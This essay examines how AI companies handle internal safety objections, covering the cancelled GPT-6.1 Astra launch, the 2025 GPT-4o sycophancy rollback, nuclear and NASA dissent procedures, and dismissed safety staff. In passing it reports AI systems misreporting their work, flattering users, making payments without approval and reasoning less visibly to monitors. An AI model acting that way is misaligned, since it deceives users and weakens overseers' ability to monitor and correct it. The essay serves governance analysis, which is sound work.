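The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety work inside OpenAI can change what the company sells. Researchers found a fault, the head of safety systems explained it publicly, and the company cancelled the launch just before its conference. The cancellation also gives some support to OpenAI's decision to place safety staff within research, since their findings evidently reached someone who could act on them.

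It is much weaker evidence of authority, because nothing public shows that management still wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing the results.

Management also had its own reasons to stop. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, so the fault that worried the researchers would have hurt the product too. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when six companies signed the Accord, and a summer of incidents had made another one more damaging. The safety staff's influence would face a harder test if a model served ordinary customers very well but helped a few people make a pathogen, or if a rival had taken the lead that quarter. OpenAI's treatment of safety researchers who left or lost their jobs around the same time is also relevant.

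Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, was not convinced that scrapping the model was a publicity stunt, though he expected some people to suspect one because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. He notes that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that investors seemed to be responding badly to talk of unsafe models.

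### Should the company be the one to decide?

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for what he calls a seemingly unilateral decision, but he objects to a private company making it. OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its own models and was slow to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Any developer also gains from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and companies further behind have more reason to ignore a warning. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

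Jackson's argument is about who should be able to block a release that the company has approved. He does not dispute that a company must always be able to hold back its own product. GPT-6 Astra illustrates his argument better than the cancelled model does. The AI Security Institute had limited time with GPT-6 Astra before launch and could not finish testing how well monitors would work on it. Its report on the simulated attacks came out 25 days after the release, which was too late to protect customers from the launch, though it could still inform them.

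Companies would still need internal safety staff if governments had to approve releases. OpenAI's researchers found the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra because they had the model, the records of its behaviour and an earlier version to compare it with. An official who saw only a finished application might have missed it, particularly if the company had no reason to volunteer bad news. Approval could also be slow or influenced by political pressure.

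Still, Jackson is right that a company can do only so much alone. Even a risk officer with a final veto could have stopped only OpenAI's model. The more authority that officer has, the more a chief executive may complain that rivals are launching while the company waits, and the company can't resolve that complaint with internal rules.

### Launches that companies drop quietly

All six cases became public because a company chose to announce or confirm them. A developer that abandons a model before giving it a name or a launch date leaves nothing for outsiders to find. The formal delays that Kolter described became known through a lawsuit, and the public still does not know which models were delayed or why.

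The public record could therefore understate the influence of internal safety staff, because it omits launches they stopped in private. It could also overstate it, because companies have good reason to publicise launches they cancelled and little reason to mention objections they rejected. Counting cancellations does not show which error is larger.

OpenAI could supply some of the missing information in the annual public report on progress towards its mission that its restructuring agreements require. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose there when and how the committee required safeguards or delayed a model. OpenAI could do so months afterwards without revealing much to a competitor.

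## Safety concerns that were overruled, and how an override should be recorded

Companies rarely publish the objections they reject, but OpenAI came close in May 2025. It had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily (sycophancy). Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about the model before launch, but the company released it anyway, largely because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

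### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checked the update in four main ways:

- Automated tests scored the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mostly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model.
- Experienced model designers spent time talking to it, which staff informally call a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
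- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The new version did well.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

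OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. One change in the update rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up, which OpenAI also counts in its user trials. A model trained to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleased them, so the trial could hardly show that a tester was wrong to think the model was off in some way users might enjoy.

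The company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI statement from the same week, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update reached many people even in a few days.

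OpenAI describes a warning that managers heard, weighed against some numbers and discounted. This was not strictly an override, because the testers were model designers rather than safety staff, and OpenAI does not report that any of them asked for a delay. It also does not name the person who made the decision or mention the Safety Advisory Group.

As a result, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user figures look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The promise about deception may have influenced the company's decision in September 2026 to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it made partly because the model misled users about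 its work, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it applied the 2025 rule.

### The first GPT-4o launch and the test in India

An earlier dispute concerned GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The Washington Post's account that July, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They alleged that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

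Some of this rests on more than anonymous sources. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reports that a representative of the preparedness team admitted that the testing, which took one week, had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

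These accounts are compatible, because a team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result. The complaint is about whether a bad result could still have changed the release date. The reports do not allege that GPT-4o failed a test or that anyone formally asked to postpone the release.

Microsoft allegedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 against OpenAI's advice. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had run the test on users of its Bing search engine without telling them and without the board's clearance. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

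Evidence that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India is much older than the claim about the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users appeared to have had access to the chatbot months before it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Semafor criticized Microsoft at the time for not initially disclosing the test or what it had learned from it. The claims about the missing clearance and OpenAI's advice come from the New Yorker's investigation.

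In a 2023 policy statement, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had used the board's review for several frontier models, "including GPT-4". The statement did not mention India, so it does not establish whether the board reviewed the earlier test there. The board could have reviewed GPT-4 only before its wider release in 2023. OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023). Microsoft went ahead, then restricted the chatbot when it behaved erratically.

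### How an objection loses

Nobody in these cases had to show that the objector was wrong, so an objection could fail for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

Timing is the simplest of them. Once a company has set a release date and sent out party invitations, giving a tester another two weeks means publicly changing its plans. If the tester had asked two months earlier, the company would only have had to change an internal schedule.

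Managers also tend to give numbers more weight than judgement. The GPT-4o testers could say only that the model felt off, while the people who favoured launching it had charts, although the charts measured something else. A manager who follows a chart and turns out to be wrong can point to it afterwards, a defence that isn't available to one who delays a launch on a colleague's hunch.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome of a safety dispute. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They could not prove it was unsafe without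 the images. A safety researcher faces the same difficulty if they must show that a model is dangerous but can't get the time or computing power for the test.

Finally, a company can define the problem as outside the scope of the review. OpenAI's blocking tests in 2025 mostly concerned malicious users, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could pass. A company could also call an early release a "test" and conclude that the board that reviews releases doesn't need to see it.

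### Two ways to object at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a written procedure for staff experts who think the agency is making a mistake, with one route for use before a decision and another for after it.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to endorse it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. The employee explains the objection on a form, their supervisor adds an opinion, and the agency records its evaluation and the outcome. Staff can attach the objection to the draft as it moves up the approval chain, so that it is available to the manager who signs.

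Despite this protection, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection, as Harrison (2018) points out in an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. Harrison recommended requiring the manager to consult the head of the office that runs the procedure before signing.

After a decision, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) directive set out these steps, with target times in business days:

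1. The employee describes the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing, the likely consequences if nothing changes, and an alternative.
2. A programme manager screens the submission within 10 days and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
3. The agency sets up a panel within 10 days, normally with three members, one of them from a list the employee supplies. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's own boss.
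4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 days. It should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that took the disputed position, decides within 30 days and gives written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. The employee has 15 days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official. The target for deciding an appeal is 77 days.

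The first decision could therefore take 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal could bring the total to more than ten months. Managers could act faster on an urgent danger, but they could also get extensions. The NRC revised the programme in March 2026 to make it much quicker, after a law and an executive order pushed the agency to speed up licensing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

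A dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows why staff objections need quick answers. One of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test run. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC agreed. Agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). Under the 2023 targets, an answer could have come months after the 62 days ended.

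AI models change faster still. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor, so a six-month review of a launch would often cover a model the company had already replaced. Non-concurrence suits release decisions better because the objection stays attached to the draft. The slower procedure would suit questions that outlast any one model, such as whether a test for biological risk is too easy.

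### NASA's formal dissent

NASA added a process for dissent to its project rules after the Columbia accident. A team member who is asked to support a decision can agree, disagree but support it anyway, or raise a formal dissent by asking higher management to review it.

The two sides then write a joint document containing the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely effects, and each side's recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If the dissenter still disagrees with the answer, the case can go up level by level to the administrator, who heads the agency. When there is no time for paperwork, both sides can present the case orally and write it down afterwards. This would work for an AI launch planned for the following morning.

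Writing the document together is harder than exchanging memos, but more useful to the senior manager who must decide. If a safety researcher and a product head agree that a model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, the manager doesn't have to work out whether the fault exists and can concentrate on how much it matters.

NASA also separates the people who run a project from those who judge its engineering and safety. The specialists have their own line of authority, so project managers who are behind schedule cannot waive the specialists' technical requirements on their own authority. According to the NRC's comparison of other organisations, NASA also has an ombudsman and an option to dissent anonymously.

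### How often dissenters win, and how they fare

The NRC received 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014 and decided 24 of them, according to the NRC (2014). It published summaries of its decisions but did not report how many employees won. In the comparison that Harrison used, NASA measured its own procedure only through survey questions. So neither agency offers a success rate that an AI company could use to predict how often its own experts would win.

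A low rate would be hard to interpret, because managers might have ignored good arguments or might have already accepted the best ones in conversation. Non-concurrences have changed some NRC decisions, though in many cases the original decision stood.

The evidence on how dissenters fare is mixed. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied said managers had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. But the survey left out anyone who had resigned, so it may have missed the unhappiest dissenters.

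Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes Senator Edward Markey, who told a congressional hearing that his staff had heard from a growing number of whistleblowers in many of the agency's offices. In 2010, the agency's inspector general looked into complaints that managers lowered the performance ratings of people who filed non-concurrences. The inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings fell right after they objected, but could not establish that the objections were the reason.

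A later internal study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), counted about five reports of reprisal in three years. Reprisal could have been rare, or people could have been afraid to report it. The study offers some support for fear of reporting. In a 2015 survey, about a third of staff thought that using either procedure would hurt a career, and about half did not know. But 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998. Years of written policy and surveys may have helped, although the study found no significant improvement after 2009.

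People can be treated fairly and still have their case decided by someone who is not neutral. *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*, a 2017 investigation by Chase and Hopkins, describes a dispute over backup safety valves at two Illinois plants. Experts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plants' owner, Exelon, to prove the valves would work in an accident. Exelon appealed to the NRC's executive director, who cancelled the order in 2016. The agency said the issue had "minimal safety significance", and Exelon said its own analysis showed the equipment was adequate.

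The executive director also normally hears appeals from the agency's own dissenters. A chief executive at an AI company is in a similar position, because the head of product, who offers revenue, and the risk officer, who does not, both bring their complaints to the chief executive.

### An override record on one page

A company can borrow from these procedures without setting up a panel. According to the comparison in Harrison's review, a manager at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-review centre who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. An AI company could require a similar memo whenever someone senior rejects a request from the risk officer or safety staff to delay, restrict or stop a release.

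Here is how such a record might look for an invented model, Heron 2, an agent that handles customers' email and pays their bills.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release Heron 2 to all customers on May 6, 2027 |
| Objection | R. Lindqvist, risk officer, April 29: "Heron sometimes pays bills without asking when a task runs for more than two hours. Wait three weeks while we test this properly." |
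| Evidence for the objection | Unapproved payments in 3 of 40 long sessions that staff ran by hand |
| Evidence against it | Unapproved payments in 4 of 5,000 automated tasks, or 0.08%; the company's limit is 0.5%. No automated task lasted longer than 20 minutes |
| Reply | T. Osei, head of product: "The testers chose difficult tasks. Few customers will run Heron for two hours, and we can refund mistakes." |
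| What both sides accept | The fault is real, and the automated tests could not have found it. They disagree about how often customers will meet it |
| Who overrules, and why | D. Marsh, chief executive, May 3: "I expect the fault to be rare and the losses small. I take responsibility for launching." |
| Conditions | Heron stops after 90 minutes and asks permission to continue. It makes no payment above $50 without confirmation. The risk officer switches payments off if customers report more than five unapproved payments in a week |
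| Review date | May 27, after 200 more long sessions. Payments stop that day unless Marsh renews the decision in writing |
| Copies | Lindqvist, Osei, internal audit and every member of the board's safety committee, on May 3 |
| Objector's comment | "This states my objection fairly. I still disagree." |

The two rows of evidence matter most. Heron is comfortably within its limit on the automated score alone, but the length of the tasks shows that the score has little bearing on the objection. A similar page for the 2025 update to GPT-4o might have helped someone notice that the users' ratings could not resolve the testers' concern.

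The payment function stops on the review date unless the chief executive looks at the new results and decides again. This keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent because people are busy with the next model and forget about it.

Directors receive the page three days before the launch, so a committee with the power to stop the launch has time to do so. The chief executive still decides and doesn't need to persuade the risk officer. If Marsh is right, the page will show that too, which will be useful the next time Lindqvist objects to something similar.

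### Why a company might resist

The company's lawyers will dislike the record, because if Heron empties a customer's bank account, the customer's lawyer will want the page where the risk officer predicted it. But a company that goes ahead for good reasons would also want evidence that it considered the danger and set conditions. Staff emails about the disagreement would probably exist even without the record.

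Managers could also avoid recording an override by persuading the objector to withdraw. That would often be a good outcome, and the NRC tries informal discussion first, but it is a problem when the objector gives up out of fatigue or fear. Internal auditors could check for this by asking a few safety staff after each launch whether they had wanted a delay but dropped the request.

Requiring too much paperwork is also a risk. Harrison found that NRC staff who filed objections worried mainly about whether the procedure worked, while the managers who ruled on them worried mainly about how much effort it took. If an AI company demanded a full page for every doubt, testers would soon keep their doubts to themselves. A tester who says only that a model feels off needs a day and a colleague to help work out why. The page isn't needed until someone asks for a change to the launch and a manager refuses.

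### What AI companies already write down

Existing documents already contain much of the material for an override record. OpenAI's written justifications and system cards cover the reasons for launching and much of the evidence. The staff comments attached to Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the objection and some of the copies, and the Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice cover the decision.

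The six companies' published frameworks do not explicitly require anyone to answer an objection in writing, name the executive who rejected it, or set a date to review the decision. Some companies may do these things privately.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update contains most of what an override record needs: the testers' doubts, the evidence against them, the reason for launching, the result and the changes that followed. It lacks the testers' own words and the name of the person who decided. OpenAI published the account on May 2, a week after the rollout, but it already knew about the doubts, the test results and its reason for launching before any user received the update.

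## What happened to safety staff who objected

The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update in 2025 were overruled but, as far as is publicly known, kept their jobs. But between December 2020 and October 2026, at least seven other people who had raised concerns lost their jobs at Google or OpenAI. At least five more resigned publicly from OpenAI or Anthropic over safety.

The companies gave reasons other than the employees' objections for all seven exits, citing the handling of confidential information in five of them. Retaliation means harming an employee for raising a concern, so whether an exit was retaliation depends on the company's motive, and outsiders rarely see good evidence of that.

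| When | Who | Main concern | Outcome | Visible change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, joint head of Google's Ethical AI team | Harms of large language models | Dismissed; Google says she resigned | New process for reviewing research papers |
| February 2021 | Margaret Mitchell, the team's other head | Google's treatment of Gebru | Dismissed | None beyond the changes above |
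| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI safety researcher | Weak protection against theft of the company's secrets | Dismissed | None clearly linked |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI governance researcher | Whether OpenAI would act responsibly as AI grew more powerful | Resigned | OpenAI dropped contract terms that restrained departing staff |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, joint head of OpenAI's superalignment team | Products taking priority over safety | Resigned | Team dissolved; new board committee |
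| January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI vice president for product policy | A planned feature for erotic chat | Dismissed | Feature postponed, for other stated reasons |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of an Anthropic safeguards research team | Pressure to set values aside | Resigned | None visible |
| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics | None made public | Left | None visible |
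| October 1, 2026 | Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI safety staff | Monitoring of models and access for outside auditors | Dismissed | Questions from members of Congress |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | Launches coming too fast for proper care | Resigned | None visible |

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors wrote a paper warning about the energy used to train large language models, the prejudices the models pick up from the internet, and the risk that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had criticised it and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate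 effect.

Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote that she had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and that it ignored relevant research. Her manager's message also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities. People outside Google cannot tell whether the dispute over the paper, her conditional offer to leave or the email decided her departure.

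Mitchell then searched her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her a month later, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

Both accounts could be accurate. An employee who expects a dispute with her employer wants copies of the evidence, which usually belongs to the employer. The employer can then dismiss her for copying it, whatever it thinks of her complaint.

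### Aschenbrenner's two documents

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company was badly protected against foreign spies stealing its models. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that managers were unhappy that the board had seen it, and that the human resources department had given him a warning.

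OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over a different document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company alleged a leak, while Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said someone at OpenAI had told him that he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the security memo.

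That last claim matters most because it would make the case retaliation even if Aschenbrenner had broken a rule by sharing the second document. The blogger thezvi concluded at the time, in *OpenAI #8*, that it was retaliation if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, and noted that nobody seemed to have denied them. A month later, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and no document has settled the question since.

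The case is discouraging for any risk officer who hopes to rely on access to the board. If Aschenbrenner is right, he got into trouble for telling the directors something they needed to know.

### Beiermeister and the adult feature

Beiermeister's team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired her in January after accusing her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults have erotic conversations. She worried about its effect on some users and doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers away from it or block material about child abuse.

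Beiermeister told the newspaper that the allegation of discrimination was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders have less evidence in this case than in any other. The accusation is unrelated to her objection, so the two could easily be a coincidence, but an employer looking for a pretext would also want an unrelated one. The colleague deserves a confidential process too, so the evidence may never become public. OpenAI postponed the feature in March, saying it had more urgent work.

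### Three dismissals on one day

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on October 1, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

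The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about OpenAI's Astra model. The model reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people, and so harder for safety staff to monitor. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked details of its designs.

The Free Press Journal summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the investigation. In September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The staff found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, some of which were set to delete messages automatically. OpenAI was already nervous because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room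 where executives met.

OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. On October 1 a spokesperson said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that the company had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Eight days later the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

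The three have described what happened in more detail, and their accounts differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished the job.
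- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their joint letter, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the four-page letter, the three deny sharing their concerns about monitoring Astra with The Information and deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

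### Was it retaliation?

Part of the case against OpenAI is that the three had campaigned inside the company for models that people can monitor and for outside scrutiny, and that two of them had just helped outsiders examine a serious failure. If Wang and Korbak are right about what the company told them, it also dismissed people on the same day over separate complaints, and the complaint against Wang had no obvious connection to a leak about Astra. That would be consistent with OpenAI wanting them gone and looking for reasons.

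It is also possible that OpenAI was investigating one leak and found other breaches. Somebody had apparently told a journalist about the model's design, and OpenAI had good reason to find out who. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution for private conversations, but an employer can't check afterwards what an employee disclosed in them. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its findings.

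OpenAI could have found genuine violations and still have retaliated. If a dozen employees used disappearing messages with friends at other companies, and OpenAI examined only the phones of those who had been pressing it about monitoring, each dismissal might be defensible even though the choice of whom to investigate was not. Aschenbrenner makes a similar complaint when he says the penalty depended on his memo. To test it, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI had treated other staff who did similar things, and the company has not published that information.

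Safety researchers are unusually at risk of breaking rules about sharing information. A product manager can do the whole job without talking to a competitor or an auditor, but Korbak had to talk to METR for his work and Balesni had to talk to other developers, so each had to decide every week what was too sensitive to share. Under a strict reading of the rules, most people in such jobs would probably break them sooner or later. It is therefore important to agree in writing, in advance, what a researcher may tell an auditor.

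Korbak also said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Saachi Jain holds that post, the company's nearest equivalent to a risk officer. She may have had excellent grounds, or may only have delivered someone else's decision. But researchers who disagree with management would normally go to her, and those who remain will have noticed that she delivered this message to Korbak.

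The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also worried that the company might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns and says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

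On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offence. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

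### The people who resigned

Resignations are easier to interpret than dismissals because the person leaving can give the reason. But people who resign tend to complain about a company's general direction, so outsiders can rarely connect their complaints to a decision anyone could check.

Kokotajlo worked on how OpenAI should govern its most advanced systems. He left in April 2024 and said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. He refused to sign a contract that would have stopped him criticising the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down, and he kept his shares.

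Leike resigned the following month. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his superalignment team had struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

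In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism from staff and to provide an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", and it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

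Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026, when he published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not describe a particular launch or a rejected objection. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes several researchers, including Sharma, who left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings within about a week.

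Another Anthropic researcher resigned publicly on September 8, and Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he thought this method no longer suited systems whose failures could do so much damage. He praised his former colleagues but said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

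Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He was criticizing how OpenAI works as a whole, so delaying a single launch would not resolve his concerns. A spokesperson responded that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Robinson's criticism carries some weight because he had led transparency work at the company, a job that required knowing what it didn't disclose.

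### Exits that may have nothing to do with safety

Bakalar left OpenAI in August 2026 after less than a year as head of ethics. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) places her exit among several by senior people "as safety concerns mount", but that timing does not establish why she left. She does not appear to have said publicly that she disagreed with the company, so for now it would be a guess to count her as either a protester or satisfied.

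The same caution applies to Johannes Heidecke and the other senior people who left that summer. It also applies to Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike and resigned within hours of him. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so few people believed he was content. But in his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

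Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the company in October 2025 for sending legal demands to nonprofit groups that had opposed its restructuring. He wrote that he might be risking his whole career. He kept his job. A few months later, OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its seven employees to other work, and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left in the summer of 2026.

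OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation, it often reorganises its safety teams, and the new title may have suited him. But he may also have been gradually punished for objecting. A demotion can harm an objector as much as a dismissal and leaves even less to investigate.

### People who objected and stayed

Most people who object probably keep their jobs, and the public hears of them only by chance. The company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers warned about deception in the model, and there are no reports that any of them suffered for it. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Google did not dismiss large numbers of them. Signing a letter with thousands of colleagues is safer than being the only person who refuses to approve a launch.

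Other objections seem to have had no effect until something went wrong. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

OpenAI later built better monitors. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it announced that the new monitors had raised an alert more than 30 hours ahead when tested on the records of the attack. The test slightly overstates how good the monitors are, because their designers already knew what to look for, but it suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful. The public does not know who the employees are, whether they still work at OpenAI, or whether anyone there has told them they were right.

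### What changed afterwards

Kokotajlo's resignation led to the clearest change. He had refused to sign the contract OpenAI gave departing staff, which banned them from criticizing the company, so he could talk about its terms. After journalists reported on the contracts in May 2024, OpenAI, which could hardly defend the terms in public, released former employees from the ban.

Leike's departure preceded a larger change, but the connection is looser. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team that he and Sutskever had led, then announced the Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks later. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, notes that it was awkward for Altman to take charge of a new safety group just after dismantling the old one. VentureBeat treated the committee as the company's attempt to answer critics on its own terms. The committee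 has since been strengthened and can now halt a release, so the resignations may have done some lasting good. But OpenAI might have created it anyway, since it had just begun training a major new model.

The dispute over Gebru changed Google's rules for research papers more than it changed anything the researchers had warned about. On the day it fired Mitchell, the company announced changes to how it reviewed papers and handled some departures. The disputed paper appeared in March 2021, and AI researchers still cite it.

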